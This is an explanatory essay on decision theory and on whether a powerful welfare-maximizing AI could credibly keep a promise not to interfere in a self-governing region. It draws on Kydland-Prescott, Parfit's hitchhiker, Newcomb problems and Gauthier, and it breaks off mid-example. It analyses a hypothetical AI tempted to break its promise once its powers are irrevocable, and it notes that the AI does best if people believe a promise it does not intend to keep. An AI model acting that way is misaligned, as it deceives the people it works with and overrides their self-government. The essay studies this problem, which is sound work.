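# Updateless decision theory and credible AI promises of non-interference

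## What is a non-interference commitment, and why would a welfare-maximizing AI want to break it?

A non-interference commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) to leave specified people, places or human decisions alone, called the protected domain, even when interfering looks better. Such promises come up in discussions of AI systems far more powerful than the people living alongside them, who may want to keep some part of life under their own control. People can plan around the promise only if it is credible, meaning they have good grounds to expect the AI to keep it.

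The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version of such a commitment in his book *Superintelligence*. In a passage quoted by Haggstrom (2014), he imagines humans letting an AI turn nearly all of the accessible universe into hedonium, matter organized to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, provided it leaves the Milky Way to them. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes limiting a superintelligence to keeping the peace between countries.

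An AI with good aims could still break a promise like this. A welfare maximizer ranks outcomes only by the total welfare they contain, regardless of whose welfare it is or who promised what to whom. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs. In some decision theories, including updateless decision theory, the agent selects a whole policy in advance (a rule that assigns an action to every situation it might observe) and follows it whatever it later learns. Updateless decision theory is appealing here because of a problem that arises when an agent does what looks best at each moment.

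Suppose humans are deciding whether to give an AI control over most of the world's industry, medicine and research. The arrangement needs the consent of the people in one self-governing region, who want to keep governing themselves. They consent on the condition that the AI stays out of their affairs, which means it may not replace their officials, steer their politics or force help on them. The AI promises, and the humans hand over the powers. Some years later, the AI sees preventable suffering in the region, for instance from a disease that it could cure but the region's own institutions are handling badly. The AI is a welfare maximizer, its estimates are correct, and nobody can take the powers back anymore.

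### How the verdict reverses while the values stay the same

An agent makes an ex ante judgement before it learns which situation it is in, and an ex post judgement afterwards. Some invented numbers show how much the two can differ. Suppose the powers let the AI add 100 units of welfare in the rest of the world. There is a one-in-ten chance that serious suffering will appear in the region, and relieving it by force would add another 20 units. The region's people will agree to the arrangement only if they expect the AI to stay out.

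Ex ante, a policy of never intervening is worth 100. A policy of intervening when suffering appears would be worth 102 on average if the AI received its powers regardless, but people who foresee that policy refuse the deal, so the policy is worth nothing. The AI therefore prefers to make the promise and keep it. Ex post, the AI already has the powers and sees the suffering. Keeping the promise now gives 100, and breaking it gives 120. The AI uses the same measure of welfare in both comparisons and makes no mistake in either.

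The reversal can happen only if someone acts on a forecast of what the AI will do. Before the handover, the AI's later conduct affects the humans' decision through that forecast. After the handover, that decision is in the past, and an agent that considers only what its next act will cause has no reason to take it into account. New information alone would not cause the reversal. If the AI were going to get the powers anyway, it would have planned from the start to step in whenever suffering appeared, and it would have carried out that plan without conflict.

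Economists worked out the same structure for governments. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave their planner every advantage: a fixed social objective that everyone accepts, and full knowledge of the size and timing of its own effects. They showed that if this planner picks the best available act at each moment, it generally fails to maximize the objective. In their two-period version, people make decisions $x_1$ and then $x_2$, the planner sets policies $\pi_1$ and then $\pi_2$, and $S$ measures social value. The functions $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. A planner who waits until the second period takes $x_1$ as given and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

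$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

The plan that actually maximizes $S$ has to satisfy a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

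The extra term is the value of how later policy changes earlier decisions by changing what people expect. In the region case, $x_1$ corresponds to the decision to hand over the powers and $\pi_2$ to the AI's conduct towards the region, so this term accounts for the 100 units. The derivatives are only an analogy here, because the region's choice is all-or-nothing. An AI that reconsiders after the handover leaves this term out. That does no harm if people ignored future policy when they decided, or if their decision didn't affect welfare, but neither is true here.

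Kydland and Prescott also give an example in which the temptation is to rescue people. Society does best if nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain, but once the houses are there, the best thing to do is to pay for dams and levees. If people knew that the government would never protect the houses, they would not build there. They know that it will, so they build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees. Here, people move onto the flood plain because they expect help, while in the earlier example, the region's people expect kindness and so turn down a deal that would have helped everyone else. In both cases, the planner does the humane thing at each step and gets a worse result than a planner who could rule out doing it.

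Kydland and Prescott's planner has reason to abandon its earlier plan even though it takes the entire future into account when it acts. They blame the lack of any mechanism that would make later policymakers consider the effect of their policy on decisions people have already made. An AI that lives through both periods becomes its own later policymaker as soon as it reopens the question, and looking further ahead would not help it.

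The rule they recommend can take more than one form. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a plain-language account of the flood example, contrasts a rule of no flood relief with a rule that sets out in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. The promise to the region's people was unconditional. They could have accepted one with exceptions for named emergencies, but outside those emergencies the AI would have faced the same temptation to break it.

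### Why good aims do not help

The economic result is surprising because it holds even when the government is benevolent. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, describes the government in these models as wanting only to maximize the utility of a typical household, yet it still has an incentive to announce one policy and carry out another. The incentive arises when people's present choices depend on what they expect the government to do and also affect others in ways the people choosing do not fully weigh. The region meets both conditions, since its consent depends on what it expects the AI to do and most of the 100 units go to people elsewhere. The AI's best outcome, at 102, is one where the region believes a promise that the AI does not intend to keep.

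Stokey adds in a footnote that the harmony of interests in these models is partly an illusion, because each household still cares about its own payoff. In the region, the difference in interests is explicit, since the people want to govern themselves and the AI's goal is their welfare. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would leave humans in the position of pets, and that its friendliness does not address the concern for freedom. A welfare maximizer can value freedom only to the extent that it makes people's lives go better. If it estimates that the cure is worth more to them than independence, it gives no further weight to the independence they have lost.

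Moral philosophers had found the same weakness in utilitarian accounts of promising. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, supposed that keeping a promise would bring the promisee 1,000 units of good and that breaking it would bring 1,001 to somebody else. A maximizer has to break it. Ross thought that hardly anyone really believes this, and that only a much greater gain could justify the breach. The utilitarian reply is that his totals leave out trust. Keeping a promise adds $x$ by strengthening people's confidence in promises generally, and breaking it takes away $y$. Ross answered by increasing the direct good of the breach to $1{,}000+x+y+z$, where $z$ is positive but can be as small as one likes. Once the lost trust is subtracted, the breach is worth $1{,}000+x+z$ and keeping the promise is worth $1{,}000+x$, so the maximizer still has to break it.

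An AI could easily be in the position of Ross's promisor, who would do more good by breaking his promise than by keeping it. The harm from lost trust is finite, and the suffering of a whole population over generations may well exceed it. That harm may also be close to zero. Ross imagined two dying men alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Whether he keeps it will not affect anyone's confidence in promises. An AI whose powers nobody can revoke would similarly have little to lose from being distrusted.

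*Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman, 2020) surveys other replies from defenders of consequentialism, the view that consequences alone decide what is right. Henry Sidgwick held that people need so badly to rely on one another that scarcely any advantage could outweigh the harm of breaking a definite promise. Others point out that people judge consequences badly and lean towards their own interests, so they do better to follow the rule of keeping promises. Both are good reasons for humans to keep promises, but they weaken as an AI becomes more capable, because it depends less on others and estimates consequences better. In a real case its estimates might still be wrong, and that doubt would be a reason to keep the promise, but the doubt would have to be large enough to outweigh the apparent gain from breaking it.

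Liberman also discusses Philip Pettit's suggestion that a consequentialist might count promise-keeping as good in itself. That would often make keeping a promise the better choice. But the AI would no longer be a welfare maximizer, and a large enough welfare gain would still outweigh the value of keeping the promise.

The AI could be tempted to break its promise even if nobody in the region is suffering. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* introduces the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being out of resources. If the AI can create such beings, they would get more welfare from the region's land and power stations than its present inhabitants do, however content those inhabitants are. The same temptation threatens Bostrom's preserve. He defends it on the ground that sparing one galaxy gives up only a small fraction of the achievable good,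 but a strict maximizer compares totals, and a galaxy's worth of hedonium would add a very large amount of welfare.

### Carlsmith on utilitarians and paperclips

"Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips and is associated with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) finds it uncomfortably similar to a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare. Both want to fill the universe with a favourite pattern, and human bodies are a poor use of atoms whether that pattern is paperclips or pleasure. Carlsmith argues that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, kill everyone too. He says welfare is a much better goal than paperclips, but that goal does not by itself protect people who stand in the way of more welfare.

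He says the problem arises because a ranking of how good the world is covers the whole world, including what people do in their own homes. He uses the term "meddling preferences" for preferences about what others do within space that is properly theirs, and liberal societies mostly ask people not to act on them. His example is a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but by ordinary liberal standards it is no more the neighbours' business than stamp collecting is.

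Carlsmith instead favors what he calls niceness, which includes giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. The wish of the region's people to keep the AI out would then be a reason for it to stay out, separate from any effect on welfare. He does not reduce ethics to everyone's preferences, partly because some people's preferences are sadistic. He also grants that preventing abuse or genocide can justify crossing a border, and observes that the crossings we accept often stop one person inside the border from violating another. He would mostly leave alone a civilization of peaceful paperclip-makers with no suffering and little happiness.

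The region's badly handled disease falls somewhere between his examples. Apart from its promise, his ethic would permit the AI to act if the region's government were torturing people, but would require it to keep away if people were merely less happy than they could be. With the disease, much would depend on whether the victims had any say in how the region deals with it. A welfare maximizer would give this distinction no weight in itself and would consider only how much welfare there was to gain.

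Carlsmith makes a good case for wanting powerful agents to care about more than total welfare, but he offers less to persuade an agent that cares about nothing else. He does mention that consequentialists often do better by following firm norms, for example because such norms have better results when one compares whole policies instead of single acts. But many of the practical benefits of tolerance come from cooperation between parties of roughly comparable power. Carlsmith thinks such a balance may hold during important stages on the way to very advanced AI, and he is reluctant to dismiss those benefits. In the region case, the balance ended with the handover.

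### Having a reason, keeping the promise, and being known to keep it

Discussions of AI promises often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the AI has reason to keep its promise, whether it will keep it, and whether humans can know that it will.

An agent may keep a promise that its own aims give it no reason to keep. Liberman reports a case from Alastair Norcross, a defender of consequentialism, in which John promises his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue to an abandoned temple. On the way a merchant offers to buy it, and selling would do more good. Norcross holds that selling is the right act. But John's firm habit of keeping his word may do more good over a lifetime than a looser one, and a man with that habit may be unable to sell. The best disposition then produces a wrong act. An AI could be in John's position if its designers had built in that disposition.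 It is a separate question whether an AI could reason its way to keeping such a promise once it had the power to interfere and saw suffering it could relieve. Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about paying for a rescue that has already happened, isolates that question.

An AI that is certain to keep its promise may still get no deal, because the region's people cannot tell it from one that would cheat. With the numbers above, that loses 100 units even though nobody acts in bad faith. Stokey shows in another setting that being able to bind oneself is different from being observed. A central bank can peg its exchange rate, which the public sees directly, or aim at a rate of money growth, which the public can only infer from inflation. A bank able to bind itself should choose whichever method controls inflation more tightly. A bank that relies on its reputation may do better with the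 exchange rate, even if it controls inflation somewhat less tightly, because people can check it. Watching the AI's actions would likewise help the region only while someone could still punish a breach. After an irrevocable handover nobody could, so the people need to know the AI's policy before they consent.

The questions affect each other, and for a maximizer they threaten to form a circle. Liberman sets out the argument, and D. H. Hodgson gave a strong version of it in 1967. A maximizer has reason to keep a promise if the other party expects it to and would suffer from being let down. The other party will expect this only if she thinks the maximizer has reason to keep the promise. But it has that reason only if she already expects it to keep the promise, so neither the expectation nor the reason can arise. Critics have weakened the argument, and Liberman thinks that a general custom of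 promise-keeping breaks the circle by giving people grounds to expect performance. She adds that the custom does not justify keeping a particular promise when breaking it would do more good, because for an act consequentialist only the consequences of that promise can justify keeping it. The region's people might therefore trust the AI because AIs had generally kept their word, but the AI would still have to decide what to do about the disease.

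## How do updateless theories solve Parfit's hitchhiker?

After the handover, the AI in the region case already has what it gained by promising, and keeping its word can only make it worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, put a person in the same position. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers her a great reward to take him home. He cannot pay until they arrive, so he has to promise, but he is hopeless at lying because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he is "never self-denying", Parfit's term for someone who never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break the promise. The driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert.

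Deciding in the desert to keep his promise would get the man home, but Parfit argues that he cannot make this decision, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The man knows that once he is home he will not pay, whatever he resolved in the desert. He would have to be someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. Parfit used the case to show that a purely self-interested disposition can be bad for the person who has it, but he did not conclude that paying is rational.

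Most discussion now uses a harsher version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. The traveller is about to die of thirst. Both the driver and the traveller are perfectly selfish, so the driver won't give a lift out of kindness and the traveller won't pay out of gratitude. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading tiny facial expressions. He offers a lift to town in return for $100 from a cash machine. The traveller says yes, but the driver sees that this is a lie and drives off. In both versions the driver is a predictor, someone who acts on a forecast of what the agent will do.

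In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the case in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, and the driver charges $1,000 and detects lies with 99% accuracy. The dollars stand for whatever the agent values, so a welfare maximizer could read them as units of welfare.

### Why causal and evidential agents refuse to pay

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best, given what it now knows. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, it picks

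$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V\mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\right].$$

Here $P$ is the agent's probabilities, $G$ is a graph of what causes what, $x$ is what the agent has observed and $V$ is the value of the outcome. The operator "do" sets the action to $a$, recalculates everything the action causes, and leaves everything else unchanged. In town, $x$ includes the fact that the driver has already given the lift, which paying cannot cause or undo. So the agent compares $999,000 if it pays with $1,000,000 if it does not, and keeps the money.

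Evidential decision theory (EDT) looks more promising at first. An EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news, so it treats its own action as evidence:

$$\mathrm{EDT}(P,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V\mid \mathrm{ACT}=a,\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\right].$$

CDT and EDT agents choose differently in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can no longer affect what they contain. The EDT agent takes only the closed box because that choice is evidence that the million is probably inside. It expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both.

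Once in town, the EDT agent also refuses to pay, because it already knows that the driver rescued it. Although drivers rescue the people who pay, paying now gives the agent no further evidence about the rescue and only leaves it $1,000 poorer. In Newcomb's problem, it left the $1,000 behind only because it could not see into the closed box.

In the desert, both agents can work out that they won't pay later, so neither can honestly say that it will. A driver who predicts with 99% accuracy leaves such an agent to die 99 times in 100.

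### When paying is the better policy

Suppose the driver forecasts correctly with probability $p$, whether the agent is a payer or not, and count being left in the desert as zero. A payer gets the lift with probability $p$ and then gives up $1,000. A non-payer gets the lift only when the driver makes a mistake. The two policies are worth

$$\text{pay: } 999{,}000\,p\qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p).$$

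At 99% accuracy, the expected value is $989,010 for a policy of paying and $10,000 for a policy of refusing. The two are equal at $p = 1{,}000{,}000/1{,}999{,}000$, so paying is better once the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%. The threshold is this close to 50% because the price is tiny compared with the value of the rescue.

For a rescue worth $R$ and a price of $c$, paying is the better policy when the driver's accuracy exceeds $R/(2R-c)$. If she asked for $500,000, she would need to be right two times in three, and as the price approaches $R$, the required accuracy approaches certainty. The formula assumes she is equally good at spotting travellers who would pay and those who wouldn't. If she gave everyone a lift, she would be right about every payer and wrong about everyone else, and an agent would do better to refuse to pay.

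Once the agent is in town, the act of paying loses it $1,000 compared with not paying, but the policy of paying gains it $979,010 compared with the policy of not paying. CDT and EDT agents compare acts rather than policies.

### Updateless decision theory as a procedure

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) proposed comparing policies, or something close to it. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all of the AI's memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The world is a larger program that runs the algorithm in one or more places, possibly including inside another party's forecast. The algorithm works out how the world would run if it returned each possible output for that input, then chooses the output with the best expected result.

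Dai's agent keeps its prior, the probabilities it had before an observation, and uses the observation only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. In most accounts of rational choice, the agent would also do a Bayesian update, setting the probability of every world that conflicts with the observation to zero and scaling up the others. People later named Dai's approach updateless decision theory (UDT) because it omits this step.

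Dai's original version chose one output for the one input received. In February 2010 he revised it so that the agent chooses a complete policy covering every input. The change matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only what to do in room 1 has to guess what the other copy will do in room 2. An agent that chooses a whole policy can settle on left in room 1 and right in room 2, and both copies will follow it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

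$$f^{*}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{f}\ \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E),\qquad \text{then, on receiving } X,\ \text{do } f^{*}(X).$$

Each $f$ is a policy, $E$ is a possible history of the world, $M(f,E)$ is how probable that history would be if the agent had policy $f$, and $U(E)$ is how good it would be. A UDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's desert would go through four steps:

1. It lists its policies. Its only choice comes in town, so there are two: pay in town, or refuse in town.
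2. It calculates what each is worth under its prior, which covers both the case where the driver stops for it and the case where she drives on. With a 99% accurate driver, the values are $989,010 and $10,000.
3. It selects the policy of paying.
4. It observes that it is in town, looks up what the policy assigns to that observation, and pays.

The first three steps do not depend on the agent being in town. If the agent recalculated in town with the probability of rescue set to 1, it would reach the CDT agent's answer and refuse to pay. Because it does not recalculate, it also avoids the problem Parfit's driver faced in the desert. He could not decide to pay because he knew that, once home, he would do whatever was best for him from then on. The UDT agent does not choose that way, so in the desert it can correctly predict that it will pay and say so without lying.

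An agent that doesn't update can still learn from experience. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. It scores better the more accurate its probabilities are. The best policy assigns to each sequence of past draws the proportion of red balls left in the urn, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9, as a Bayesian would. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, observe that responding to evidence as a Bayesian would is usually the best policy, and that an agent choosing among all policies can select it. The two approaches recommend different actions when someone's behaviour depends on what the agent would do after a particular observation, as the driver's does.

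The procedure does not make the agent value honesty. If the driver's predictions were no better than chance, the better policy would be to promise to pay and then not pay, and a UDT agent would follow it.

### Transparent Newcomb and costless commitment

Many people feel that the hitchhiker ought to pay. Far fewer feel that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind in Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 in the first box on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full, and the most common view is that it should take everything. CDT and EDT agents do so, because they can already see the million and taking the extra $1,000 loses them nothing.

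Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the hitchhiker's problem again. The full box corresponds to the rescue, and the $1,000 left behind corresponds to the payment. The match is exact if the hitchhiker already has $1,000 in the bank, which adds $1,000 to every total in the desert problem. A rescued hitchhiker then ends up with $1,000,000 after paying or $1,001,000 without paying, and one left in the desert has only the $1,000. These are the payoffs with transparent boxes, provided that an agent facing an empty second box takes the $1,000. At 99% accuracy, an agent that would leave the $1,000 when the second box is full expects $990,010, and one that would take it expects $11,000.

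Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the two cases differently because of how the stories are told. One describes a pile of money in plain view, while the other evokes death in the desert and makes refusing to pay a betrayal of someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But if people want to pay in the hitchhiker case because of its moral details, their reaction is also weak evidence for a theory in which gratitude plays no role.

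The predictor in these cases has to forecast a policy, not just an act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that forecasting only the act can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the predictor puts a million in the box if and only if the agent will in fact take one box, and the agent has resolved to take one box only when the million is missing. Whatever the predictor does, she will be wrong, which contradicts the assumption that she is accurate. The contradiction disappears if she forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The driver already makes this kind of forecast, because she asks what the traveller would do in town, and that question has an answer even if she leaves him where he is.

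CDT and EDT agents both see the value of committing to the better policy. If offered a binding contract before the prediction, either would sign, raising its expected winnings with transparent boxes from $11,000 to $990,010. But a binding contract takes foresight and often money, and a person whose car breaks down unexpectedly may have had no chance to arrange one. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, an agent can get the same results without a contract, or even an earlier promise to itself, if it works out which commitment it would have wanted to make and acts accordingly. An accurate predictor will have foreseen that the agent would act this way.

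This is sometimes called costless commitment. The agent saves the cost of the contract but still pays the $1,000 later. It gets the lift only because the driver can tell whether it will pay.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent could only partly achieve the same result by rewriting its own code. Before any predictor has examined it, the agent has good causal reasons to turn itself into one that keeps such commitments. It has no such reason for predictions already made, because nothing it does now can change them. It would therefore become reliable towards people who examine it after the rewrite but stay unreliable towards those who examined it earlier.

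Some philosophers deny that a decision theory is to blame for these losses. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne held that if a rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, this does not count against the rule. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes a middle position, treating the reason to pay as a separate consideration, similar to cooperating with one's past self, that need not be part of a theory of choice.

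### Functional decision theory, and which part of it makes the agent pay

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V\mid \mathrm{do}\big(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\big)\right].$$

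The underlined expression is a variable in the agent's world model that represents the output of the agent's own procedure on these inputs. The graph $G$ must now show what depends on that output, as well as ordinary causes and effects.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but they give the same answer if both work properly. The driver's mental model of the traveller and the traveller himself are like the two calculators. An FDT agent in town that considers refusing to pay therefore imagines a world in which the driver predicted the refusal and probably left it behind. It can do this even when it is certain that it is in town, because the observation $x$ only selects which output the agent is setting and does not remove the driver's other possible decision from the calculation.

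The formula departs from CDT in two ways, which MacDermott and colleagues separate using a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph has a node $D$ for the agent's decision. Theirs adds a second node, $\tilde{D}$, for the rule that produces the decision, and the predictor's forecast depends on $\tilde{D}$. The first difference is whether the agent chooses $D$ after taking its observations into account or chooses $\tilde{D}$ without doing so. They call an agent that does the latter updateless. The second difference is whether the arrows in the graph represent only physical causes or also logical connections like the one between the calculators.

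The logical connections matter in a dilemma between twins. Two agents with the same source code, in separate rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. MacDermott and colleagues work out what six combinations imply:

| Theory | What the agent maximizes | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
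|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid D,\mathrm{Obs}]$ | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(D),\mathrm{Obs}]$ | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | as CDT, with logical connections | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid \tilde{D}]$ | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | $\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D})]$ | one box | one box | defect |
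| FDT | as updateless CDT, with logical connections | one box | one box | cooperate |

The transparent Newcomb column also applies to the hitchhiker, where agents that don't update pay the driver and agents that do update refuse. An updateless CDT agent pays by considering only ordinary causation, since the traveller's disposition physically affects his face, and his face affects the driver. An agent that updates on being in town keeps the money, even if it recognizes logical connections. Both parts of being updateless, choosing a policy and not updating first, are necessary. An agent that chose a policy after taking into account that it was in town would choose to refuse.

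So the case for paying does not depend on the most contested part of FDT. But the logical connections can matter for a promise when the predictor has studied something other than the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who has obtained an AI's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident the AI will pay. An updateless CDT agent pays, because it regards the program the blackmailer studied as causally separate from itself. A UDT agent refuses, because it treats that program and itself as running the same procedure. The blackmailer foresees this and never releases the virus. An AI would be in a comparable position if people had judged its promise by examining an earlier copy, though those people would not be trying to extort it.

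Neither UDT nor FDT is a finished theory. FDT's formula requires a graph of what depends on the agent's procedure, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The difficulty is partly logical. A deterministic procedure gives one answer to a given question, so asking what would happen if it gave another is asking about something impossible. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that any agent that compares options faces this problem, whichever theory it follows. But CDT needs only the physical effects of the alternative act, and scientists know a good deal about how to discover those by experiment.

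Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that needs no graph. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches for a mathematical proof that adopting one of its policies would lead to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. With an infallible driver, the hitchhiker finds no proof that either policy gets it to town for free. The next-best outcome is being in town and $1,000 poorer. The hitchhiker finds a proof that paying leads to this outcome, so it pays. No real computer could carry out the full search, because the agent would need a way to know when no proof exists. The method also works poorly when outcomes depend on chance, because there may be no proof that a policy leads to any particular result.

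MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It requires only knowledge of how policies correlate with outcomes, and as far as they can tell, it disagrees with FDT only in problems that may not be well defined. The choice between these versions hardly matters for the hitchhiker, because the problem stipulates that the driver is accurate and any of them can use that fact.

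### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced a harder case in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A highly reliable predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

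Before the toss, and with a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(1{,}000)=450,$$

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. If Omega makes mistakes, equally often about payers and non-payers, paying is still the better policy as long as it is right more than 55% of the time. CDT and EDT agents would agree to pay if someone asked them before the toss, as *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, and they refuse when the moment comes. By then each of them is comparing a loss of $100 with no loss.

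Dai uses the same problem, with a prize of $10,000, as the first example of his theory. He writes it as a short program with one branch for heads and one for tails. The agent's response to heads appears in both. In the heads branch, it determines whether the agent hands over $100, and in the tails branch, Omega's forecast of it determines whether the agent receives the prize. Even after receiving the input "heads", the agent still gives each branch half the weight, so it pays.

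The calculation follows the same steps as in the desert, but the result is much harder to accept. An agent that pays the driver is alive in town because it is the kind of agent that pays, and it is $999,000 better off than if she had left it behind. An agent that pays Omega gains nothing, because it would have received the prize only if the coin had landed the other way. Agents disposed to pay Omega do better on average, but every one that actually hands over money is worse off for having that disposition.

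The two problems also differ in what the agent has to set aside. The hitchhiker is in town largely because of its own policy, so it is at least natural to say that its policy is still at stake there. The coin would have landed heads whatever policy the agent had. To pay Omega, the agent must keep giving weight to an outcome that it knows did not happen and that it could never have influenced, using odds from its prior, and choosing that prior is itself a problem. If Omega offered the same bet a hundred times, the agent could see the payments as part of a profitable policy, but with a single toss it cannot expect to win the money back later.

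The disease in the self-governing region resembles both Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. The AI has its powers because of a forecast of its policy, just as the hitchhiker was rescued because of one. But the suffering, like the coin flip, would have turned out the same whatever the policy was. An updateless AI that stays out has to choose as if it had learned neither that it already has the powers nor that this is one of the unlucky regions. In one respect it is in a better position than the agent that pays Omega, because the welfare it gained from the bargain exists in the same world as the suffering it leaves alone.

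## Is it rational to keep the promise after the benefit has arrived?

Travellers who would pay the driver do better than those who would not, but a policy of paying could be the best one to have even if the payment itself is irrational. An AI that took this view after the handover would think it was making a mistake each day it left the region alone.

### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit thought it could be rational to make yourself act irrationally. In an example he named after the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The robber may kill the whole family anyway to avoid getting caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but threats no longer work on him, so the robber has no reason to stay.

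Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that taking the drug was rational but the beatings and the burning were not. The robber watched the man swallow the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts do nothing to convince him. They are side effects of a useful state of mind. Parfit would likewise say that the traveller has good reason to become someone who pays the driver, but acts irrationally when he pays.

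The philosopher David Gauthier held the opposite view. In his book *Morals by Agreement*, he compared a straightforward maximizer, who always does what is best for herself from then on, with a constrained maximizer, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep theirs. Other people can partly tell which kind of person they are dealing with, so they offer the constrained maximizer agreements that they don't offer the straightforward one. Gauthier concluded that constrained maximization is the rational disposition, and that the acts it leads to are rational too.

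In Parfit's main counterexample, two men are on a desert island. One has a bomb and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set it off. The other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational. He later added the condition that acquiring the disposition to ignore threats must in fact have made the person's life go better. Parfit therefore changed the story so that ignoring threats had saved the man's life some time earlier and a rescue party had just landed. Under Gauthier's revised rule, it is still rational for the man to ignore the threat and die rather than hand over a coconut.

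Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting. The man could then rationally hand over the coconut, but people could also rationally break their promises. Being trustworthy helps someone while they negotiate an agreement. Once it is made, they do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to cheat, if nobody will find out. An AI with irrevocable powers has even less to fear, since it can cheat openly.

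### Gauthier's farmers and McClennen's resolute chooser

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives an argument that depends less on dispositions. Two farmers would both gain by helping each other harvest. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and after the harvest he will sell his farm and retire to Florida. She will help him only if she expects him to help her in return, and he is a poor liar.

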